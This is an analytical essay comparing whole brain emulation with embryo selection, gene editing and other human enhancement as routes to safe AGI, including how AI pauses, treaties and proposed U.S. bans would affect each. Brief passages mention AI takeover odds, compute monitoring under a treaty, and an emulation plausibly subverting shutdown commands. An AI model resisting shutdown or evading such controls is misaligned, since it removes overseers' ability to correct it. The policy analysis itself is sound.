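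Waiting for a pause before spending the money looks better. Once a pause is in force, the estimate no longer has to be multiplied by the 10% chance of getting one, so the same programme would return about one basis point per billion. But if nobody has prepared, the preparation will use up part of the pause. A sensible compromise might be to pay for plans, trained staff and tests on small animals now, and buy the 16,000 microscopes once a pause begins.

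### What a pause would do to emulation research

A pause on AI would give emulation more time, but it could also slow emulation down. A commenter on *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* pointed out that a general pause would stop work on successors to AlphaFold, the kind of tool the proposal needs. The author agreed that this would be unwise, and said that most people who talk about a pause mean general-purpose language models above a certain level, such as OpenAI's o1 or o3. Much stronger models are now in everyday use, so a pause at that level would mean withdrawing existing products as well as stopping new ones.

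Researchers could do much of the work on emulation with narrow AI tools. Small networks already trace neurons about as well as general models do, and take little computing to train. But a pause would also stop the programming and scientific advice that AI provides from improving.

To see how much this could matter, take the earlier example of an emulation programme that would last 20 years without AI. Suppose tools that keep improving would make 60% of the work ten times faster, shortening the programme to 9.2 years, while frozen tools would make only 40% of it three times faster, shortening it to 14.7 years. At a collapse rate of 5% a year, the pause would last long enough 63% of the time in the first case and 48% in the second. Emulation would still be much more likely to come first than in an unrestricted race, but a carelessly drafted pause could lose a good part of that advantage.

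The computers could be a bigger problem. A single emulation needs roughly 20,000 to 44,000 H100s, more than enough to train a powerful AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would prohibit building new AI data centres. It wouldn't stop a first emulation, because existing data centres are large enough, but 50 emulations would need one to two million H100s. Over 20 years, data centre owners would also have to replace their chips, and chip companies would have less reason to improve them if they lost most of their AI customers.

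An international treaty would probably involve much closer inspection. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) draws on MIRI's research to propose an international body that monitors AI development and enforces bans on large training runs. The plan relies on the United States and China to lead a coalition that would limit the number of operations used in training and track where AI chips are and what they are used for. The plan would not restrict current, safe uses of AI.

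Scher acknowledges that harmless AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. An emulation may be easier to recognise than most programs, since it hardly uses the circuits that multiply dense grids of numbers, which perform most of the computation in AI training. A treaty could require emulation centres to use chips without those circuits. These chips would be about 15 times slower for AI, but 44,000 of them could still match about 3,000 ordinary H100s, so inspectors would still have to watch them.

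Scher's proposal would also restrict research, and the version with a US–China coalition would prohibit work that advances towards superintelligence. That ban could easily cover research on the rules by which neurons learn, since AI developers might use them to build brain-inspired AI. A pause would make it illegal to use such a discovery this way, which would reduce the spillover from emulation. But publishing the discovery would give anyone planning to break the pause a better method, which might make the pause more likely to collapse. An emulation project might therefore have to work in secret, which would make its mistakes harder to find.

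### Whether a ban would cover emulations

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarizes the bill by Sanders and Casar, which would ban two kinds of AI system. The first is a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

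A successful human emulation would match human performance by definition. The bill would therefore ban it, even if it ran at ordinary speed and copied a person of average ability, unless the law treated it as something other than an AI system. A mouse emulation would probably be legal. A human model with fixed synapses might be too, because it couldn't learn, but a prosecutor could argue that adding the learning rules was an easy modification.

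The bill's penalties would be awkward to apply to emulations. Developers could face up to 20 years in prison, and the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. If that included an emulation, a copy of a person would be destroyed. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that the bill also covers systems with dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". An emulated person who knew about computers might well have both that ability and a strong reason to use it.

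The definition may also be broad enough to ban the tools that emulation researchers use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. Reason also reports that Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That ban would probably allow researchers to create an emulation, but it might prohibit the emulation from enhancing itself or designing safer AI, the two things people most want an emulation to do.

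Senate bill 2938, by contrast, defines an advanced AI system as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the website Congress Docket. Building an emulation from a scan involves little training in the usual sense, but the emulation learns as it runs, and a regulator would have to decide whether that everyday learning counted as training. If it did, an emulation with efficient software would pass the limit after about five years of its own experience, or one calendar year at five times human speed, based on djbinder's central estimate of about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

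According to the text on Congress.wiki, the same bill defines an AI system as a model, program or tool "within the field of artificial intelligence". An emulation is a program, but its makers could argue that it belongs to neuroscience. A court might disagree, particularly if the makers had used machine learning to fill gaps in the brain data.

A pause meant to lead to emulation would therefore need an explicit exemption for emulations. The exemption would have to specify who could be copied, how many copies could run and how fast, and whether they could change themselves. It would also need a test to exclude brain-inspired AI. Bostrom suggests that an emulation should reproduce the values or mental tendencies of a particular person or a generic human. This is sensible in principle, but no laboratory test can yet show that an emulation does this for a worm, let alone a person. AI companies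 would also have a strong incentive to describe their products as emulations.

### Emulation and quicker ways out

Emulation has some advantages as a planned end to a pause. Building the first one requires thousands of microscopes and many visible steps, so countries could see how far their rivals had got. A successful fish or mouse emulation would also show the public progress toward the end of the pause. By contrast, a promise to lift the pause once AI is safe gives people little idea of how long they must wait.

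A pause could last longer if it had a believable end. If an emulation programme reduced the pause's collapse rate from 10% to 8% a year, the chance of lasting 20 years would rise from 14% to 20%. This gain of six percentage points is 20 times the 0.3% in djbinder's calculation, which assumes that research has no effect on the collapse rate. The actual effect would depend on politics, and the programme could instead make collapse more likely. Many people might object to copying brains, and governments would have to agree on whose brains to copy.

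Supporters of a pause also see other ways it could end. Safety researchers could use the time to find a convincing method for controlling engineered AI. A regulator could write rules that the public accepted, as Sanders and Casar intend. Some people would rather wait until philosophers better understand how to reason about values, and then build an AI that reasons about them well.

Emulation matters as an exit only if it is ready before any of these. Suppose the pause collapses at a rate of 5% a year, another good exit appears at the same rate, and emulation takes 20 years. The chance that neither happens first is:

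e^(−(0.05 + 0.05) × 20) ≈ 14%

The pause would collapse first 43% of the time, and the other exit would come first equally often. If a crash programme took 11 years, emulation would be the way out 33% of the time. Emulation would therefore be a useful fallback if the other methods proved very difficult, but neglecting those methods to pursue it would be a mistake.

Using living people for most of the research would also be cheaper. Twenty emulations running at five times human speed would cost about $7 billion a year. That would pay for about 17,500 senior experts working full time at $200 an hour, and together they would work 40 times as many hours as the emulations. Emulations would be better only if the work couldn't be divided up and one person had to do five years of thinking in one year, or if a government trusted a particular person far more than anyone else. Living researchers could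 start on the first day of the pause, and biological enhancement might produce more capable researchers before the first emulation was ready.

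## Emulation compared with biological enhancement of human intelligence

Biological enhancement would make people more intelligent by changing their genes, their brain chemistry or the connections in their brains. Like emulation, it could produce more capable humans before anyone builds AGI. Most of the methods work on embryos, so the enhanced people would take about two decades to grow up. But biological enhancement builds on brains that already work, so nobody has to discover how neurons learn.

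In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen, the critic of emulation research, argues that safe AGI probably depends on philosophical problems that people now alive can't solve in time. Benson-Tilsen's proposed answer, one of the most ambitious goals for enhancement, is to create many people seven standard deviations above average in ability. On an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, this would mean an IQ of 205, which about one person in a trillion would have by chance.

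### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic can take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA. A polygenic score then adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait, and the clinic implants the embryo with the best score. The expected gain in IQ is:

gain = Eₙ × σ × r

Eₙ is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos is above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. σ is the genetic spread among siblings in IQ points, and r is the correlation between their predicted and actual genetic differences.

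Shulman and Bostrom did an early version of this calculation, using a spread of 7.5 points, in a paper that MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) announced. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), their simulation of 10 million couples gave an average gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. The formula gives the same answer for a perfect predictor (1.54 × 7.5 × 1).

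Real predictors are less accurate. GeneSmith, a pseudonymous writer who runs a gene-editing start-up, published *The Practical Guide to Superbabies* in April 2026. According to a comment on the guide, the IQ of a randomly chosen embryo has a standard deviation of 10.6 points, which a score from the American company Herasight reduces to 9.3. The predicted IQs therefore have a standard deviation of √(10.6² − 9.3²), or about 5.1 points, which makes r about 0.68.

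The geneticist Sasha Gusev is more sceptical. Gusev's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that even an ideal score of this type would explain only 14% of the variation in IQ once family background is excluded. The published score that Gusev examined explained 4.9%. Converting these figures to the same scale gives:

| Predictor | r | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
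|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 8.7 points | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| Herasight's | 0.68 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 12.8 |
| Gusev's ceiling | 0.53 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Published score | 0.31 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Noisy tests may explain why Herasight's figure is above Gusev's ceiling. UK Biobank, a large British source of genetic data, uses a short test with a retest correlation of only 0.61, compared with 0.9 for the best tests. If the data behind Gusev's ceiling were equally noisy, correcting for this would raise the gain from ten embryos to 7.8 points. Herasight's predictor would then already be as good as Gusev thinks possible, which would be surprising. Herasight has not published its full method, so other researchers can't check its figure.

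Couples also rarely have ten embryos. A typical IVF cycle produces about five, according to Constantin's *Superbabies* (2024), and some don't survive storage or lead to a birth. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses with the weaker scores available in 2016. In theory, choosing the best of ten would have gained about 3 points, but the realistic gain was estimated at 0.39 points in one group of patients and 0.68 in another.

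Embryo selection would do little for AGI safety, even with Herasight's accuracy and ten embryos per couple. If 10,000 couples from the general population used it, about 50 of their children would have an IQ above 145, compared with 13 or 14 without selection. At $50,000 a couple, the screening would cost $500 million, and the world already has more than 10 million people with an IQ that high. Shulman and Bostrom also expected selection on its own to have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

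Companies that now sell embryo scoring include Herasight, Nucleus Genomics and Orchid Health (Small, 2026, *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies’ Eye Color and IQ*), though Orchid did not offer IQ predictions when GeneSmith's guide appeared. Herasight also sells a cheaper version without the IQ score. One reader of the guide objected that the benefits could go only to wealthy families.

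Live Science reported in February 2026 that researchers and regulators had not agreed on when such scores are good enough to use. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a clinical study of breast cancer scores, advises against using them routinely to choose embryos. In Fortune's *Silicon Valley sets its sights on building the perfect baby* (2025), Stanford law professor Hank Greely said scientists "know almost nothing about" the genetics of traits such as intelligence and personality. His claim seems too strong for intelligence, since even Gusev's figures imply a gain of a few points. But nobody has checked the predictions against the adult IQs of children chosen this way. The first company to offer selection for enhancement started only around 2023.

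### Several generations in a laboratory

Selection would be far more powerful if researchers could repeat it without waiting for each generation to grow up. In 2009, Carl Shulman described a way to do this called iterated embryo selection. Researchers would choose the best embryos, extract stem cells from them and turn those into eggs and sperm. They would then combine the eggs and sperm into new embryos and choose again.

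Shulman and Bostrom allow up to six months for the stem cells to become mature eggs and sperm. If each round gained 7.8 points, five rounds would take about two and a half years and gain 39 points. The real total would be lower, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation and the score was not designed for such unusual genomes.

The main obstacle to iterated embryo selection is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, cites a Metaculus forecast that the first baby from such cells will be born around the mid-2030s. Branwen guessed that the full method was more than ten years away and that the first embryos would cost $1 million to $100 million. At that price, a laboratory could not repeat the process for every couple, so parents might have to raise a child unrelated to them.

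### Editing genes

Gene editing could raise intelligence more than embryo selection because the effects of many edits add up, while each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. In *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), GeneSmith estimates that the best of 500 embryos would be about 12 IQ points above the parents' average, while 500 edits would add about 50 points.

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 by injecting CRISPR, a tool that changes DNA at chosen places, into embryos. GeneSmith thinks this method could make perhaps five edits before the embryo's cells start dividing. To make hundreds, researchers would have to edit stem cells over many rounds, check for mistakes and grow the correctly edited cells. In early 2025 the record was about ten edits.

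They would then have to turn an edited cell into a baby. Benson-Tilsen considers this the main bottleneck, because the cell needs the right epigenomic state (the chemical marks that control which genes are active). Human stem cells grown in culture normally lose the ability to form a whole organism.

A protein called super-SOX may solve part of this problem. In December 2023, the biologist Sergiy Velychko and colleagues reported that it led to an 800% increase in the share of mice made from stem cells that survived to adulthood. One cell line led to live births 90% of the time. But some cells lost their imprinting, the marks that show which parent a gene came from, and a donor embryo would still have to supply the placenta. Velychko needed $4 million to begin testing the method in monkeys. By early 2025, GeneSmith had raised about $100,000 for this research.

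Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight thinks that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. Herasight sells embryo testing, the main alternative to editing, so it has an interest in editing seeming far off. But GeneSmith has the opposite interest and was describing a technique that had not yet worked in primates.

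It is also uncertain whether 500 edits would add 50 points. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a score can predict intelligence well using a variant that has no effect itself but sits near one that does. Selection still works with such a score, but editing the variant without an effect does nothing. GeneSmith's estimate allows for this uncertainty, but it also assumes that the effects keep adding up in combinations no human has ever had.

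GeneSmith supports that assumption with the example of chickens, which breeders have made about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. Modern chickens are not especially healthy, which GeneSmith blames on breeders caring mainly about productivity. GeneSmith would keep the first edited children close to the natural human range. Gusev gives another reason for caution. In several studies, the variants linked to a trait in children seemed to have the opposite effect when their parents carried them. Nobody has a good explanation, so the scores may contain errors that geneticists don't yet understand.

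Benson-Tilsen also arrives at a gain of about 50 IQ points, or 3.3 standard deviations, by assuming that a laboratory improves the genetic score by ten standard deviations and that a third of this carries over to IQ. A child of average parents would then be less than halfway to the goal of seven standard deviations.

The law is another obstacle. In early 2025, a clause in the annual US spending bill barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for heritable gene editing. GeneSmith counted over a dozen countries with no law against it, and five whose bans had exceptions, mostly to prevent disease.

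### Changing adult brains

Treatments for adults would avoid the two-decade wait, but they are the least developed methods. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling for gene editing in adult brains is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Many of the relevant genes are no longer active by adulthood, and many cells would not receive the edits. Viruses could carry the editing tools, but getting them into most of the brain would be hard, as with E11 Bio's barcodes.

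More speculative ideas include drugs that restore a child's capacity to learn, and surgery to add more than 100 million lab-grown neurons. The surgery would be risky, and the new cells might not connect in a useful way. Benson-Tilsen doesn't know whether the drugs make sense at all.

Brain–computer interfaces use electrodes to exchange signals with neurons. Current implants have fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen estimates that a major improvement in problem-solving would take over a million. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. Even with better electrodes, programmers wouldn't know what the computer should do with the signals to help a person think.

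Benson-Tilsen suggests using the electrodes to link distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people, because neurons can already use signals from other neurons. Linking two people might need about a hundredth as many connections, but it is unclear how much better a linked pair would be at philosophy than two people talking.

### Time to first effect

The table compares several routes using the earlier short and long AGI timelines, which have median dates of 2031 and 2046. The start dates for editing and iterated selection are fairly optimistic assumptions.

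| Route | First births | Ready to work | AGI still absent, short | AGI still absent, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation, hopeful crash programme | – | End of 2039 | 16% | 64% |
| Embryo selection | End of 2027 | End of 2047, at age 20 | 5% | 48% |
| Emulation, Schons's optimistic date | – | About 2048 | 5% | 47% |
| Editing with hundreds of changes | End of 2036 | End of 2056, at age 20 | 2% | 35% |
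| Iterated embryo selection | End of 2041 | End of 2061, at age 20 | 1% | 30% |

None of these routes is likely to matter on the short timeline. Only a treatment for adults could arrive much sooner, and nobody has a credible schedule for one.

On the long timeline, emulation is faster if everything goes well, but its dates are much less certain. The crash programme has a 64% chance of arriving before AGI if it finishes on time, but only 13% given the one-in-five chance of finishing on time assumed earlier. If editing keeps to its own schedule, there is a 35% chance that AGI will still be absent when the children turn 20, so editing would match emulation's 13% if it had a 37% chance of keeping to that schedule. Little research remains once the children are born, but most people aren't ready to lead difficult research at 20. If they started at 25, the chance that AGI was still absent would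 fall from 35% to 30%.

A pause on AI would have to last 30 years or more for gene-edited children to grow up, though it could be shorter if researchers perfected the technique beforehand. Benson-Tilsen expects AGI to be some decades away, and points out that delaying it helps only if people have a way to use the extra time. GeneSmith is less hopeful, and thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI takes over before the first enhanced generation grows up. GeneSmith expects gene editing to matter strategically in perhaps 10% to 20% of futures, mainly those where AGI takes a long time or is delayed by a war or AI disaster.

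### Better people or more of them

Emulation multiplies existing abilities. A project could copy an outstanding adult researcher, with all their training, and 20 copies could start work the same day. But the copies would be no cleverer than the original, at least at first. Genetic enhancement could produce people with abilities that nobody has now, though each would work at ordinary speed and on one problem at a time.

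If 10,000 children of average parents each gained 50 IQ points, and their IQs varied as much as other people's, about 38 of them would have an IQ of 190 or more, compared with about eight people in the world today. Tests can't measure IQ reliably that far from the average, and a high score doesn't guarantee good judgement. Still, a few dozen such people might solve problems that 20 copies of an existing researcher could not.

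Enhancement is also much cheaper. GeneSmith expects that tens to hundreds of millions of dollars would produce significant progress. A human emulation would cost tens of billions to develop on Schons's optimistic estimate, and at least $40,000 an hour to run, whereas enhanced people would need schooling and then a salary.

Some mistakes would be impossible to undo. An edited child can't consent, and would pass the changes on to any children of their own. The operators of an emulation could stop it or restore an earlier version, but this would be a serious thing to do to a person, and it wouldn't help if somebody had stolen a copy. Embryo selection carries less risk because it chooses among embryos the parents could have conceived anyway.

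Benson-Tilsen also thinks emulations are more likely than enhanced humans to end up with distorted values. The deeper brain structures most closely tied to values are more varied than the cortex and so harder to model, and engineers would fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work. An enhanced child would have a human brain and a human upbringing.

Biologically enhanced people wouldn't necessarily have good intentions. A reader of *How to Make Superbabies* warned that much cleverer people might treat the rest of humanity as people treat animals. Another replied that the enhanced would be a small minority who could have children with everyone else, and saw no sign that today's cleverest people regard others as worthless. This reply is reasonable for a modest increase in intelligence, but weaker for people far outside the present range.

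The public mostly disapproves of choosing embryos for intelligence. Three surveys cited by *Iterated embryo selection* found approval of 13%, 19% and 28%. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to attitudes towards IVF before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, after which approval rose sharply. The birth of healthy children after embryo selection might change opinions in the same way. Benson-Tilsen calls heritable genetic engineering the most politically contentious of all the methods, so editing would probably take longer to gain acceptance. Emulation could face legal problems too, since the superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar propose could cover a successful emulation.

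### What each plan would give AI developers

Research on genetic enhancement produces very little knowledge that would help anyone build AGI, because researchers can use polygenic scores to rank genomes without learning how a brain thinks. A half-successful enhancement programme would produce slightly cleverer people rather than the brain-inspired AI that might come from a half-successful emulation programme.

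Bostrom accepted in 2014 that enhancing human intelligence would bring machine superintelligence sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still thought it better on balance for a more competent generation to oversee the transition, and called enhancing humans first perhaps the most attractive path to superintelligence. MIRI was less sure in 2013. It thought a smarter population might be wiser about AI, but that extra talent might advance AGI more than safety, because work on AGI is easier to divide among many people.

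Enhanced researchers would grow up decades from now, when AI may do most AI research. In that case they would not speed up the research much, but they might also be unable to understand or control the AI. During a pause, most of them could work on safety, because the law would limit what else they could do. This is one reason enhancement fits better with the long halt that Yudkowsky and MIRI favour than with an open race.

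### Strategists' preferences

MIRI once saw the two plans as closely related. In 2013 it suggested that iterated embryo selection might be the only method besides emulation that could increase intelligence enough to change the odds of safe AGI. Its 2024 strategy still listed both, but Yudkowsky has emphasised enhancement. One reader of *How to Make Superbabies* complained that people were deferring to Yudkowsky, who had explained little of his reasoning for this preference.

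Benson-Tilsen gives more detailed reasons for preferring enhancement. An emulation team has to create a working mind from nothing, and can't easily test the parts separately because it has no reliable standard to compare them with. Changing a brain that already works is a smaller step. Benson-Tilsen calls enhancement "the only way forward for humanity", but that claim is hard to defend if AGI arrives before the enhanced children grow up.

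The case for emulation depends on the speed and number of emulations, and no biological method could match the thousandfold speedup that Salamon imagined. *Superintelligence 27* also cites Bostrom's point that the group with the first emulations might gain a long enough lead to develop AI without interference from rivals. But if early emulations are as slow and scarce as current estimates suggest, emulation loses much of its advantage over a well-educated group of enhanced people.

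### Enhanced scientists as a step towards emulation

A funder could support both emulation and biological enhancement, because they need different equipment and mostly different scientists. If emulation arrived in 2064, the median date in Sandberg's model, children born with edited genes at the end of 2036 would be 27 and might have worked on emulation for several years. On Schons's optimistic schedule, emulation would arrive while they were still at school.

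People with biologically enhanced intelligence would probably contribute most by working out why a brain model fails and what to measure next, though they would first have to learn laboratory skills like anyone else.

A later project could scan someone whose intelligence had been biologically enhanced. The emulations would share that person's higher ability, and they could be run in large numbers and at high speed. *Superintelligence 27* notes that emulations smarter than present-day humans would make the later transition to engineered AI safer in some of the same ways as enhancement. But the scan would destroy the volunteer's brain, and a group of people that capable might find a way to make AGI safe without being copied.
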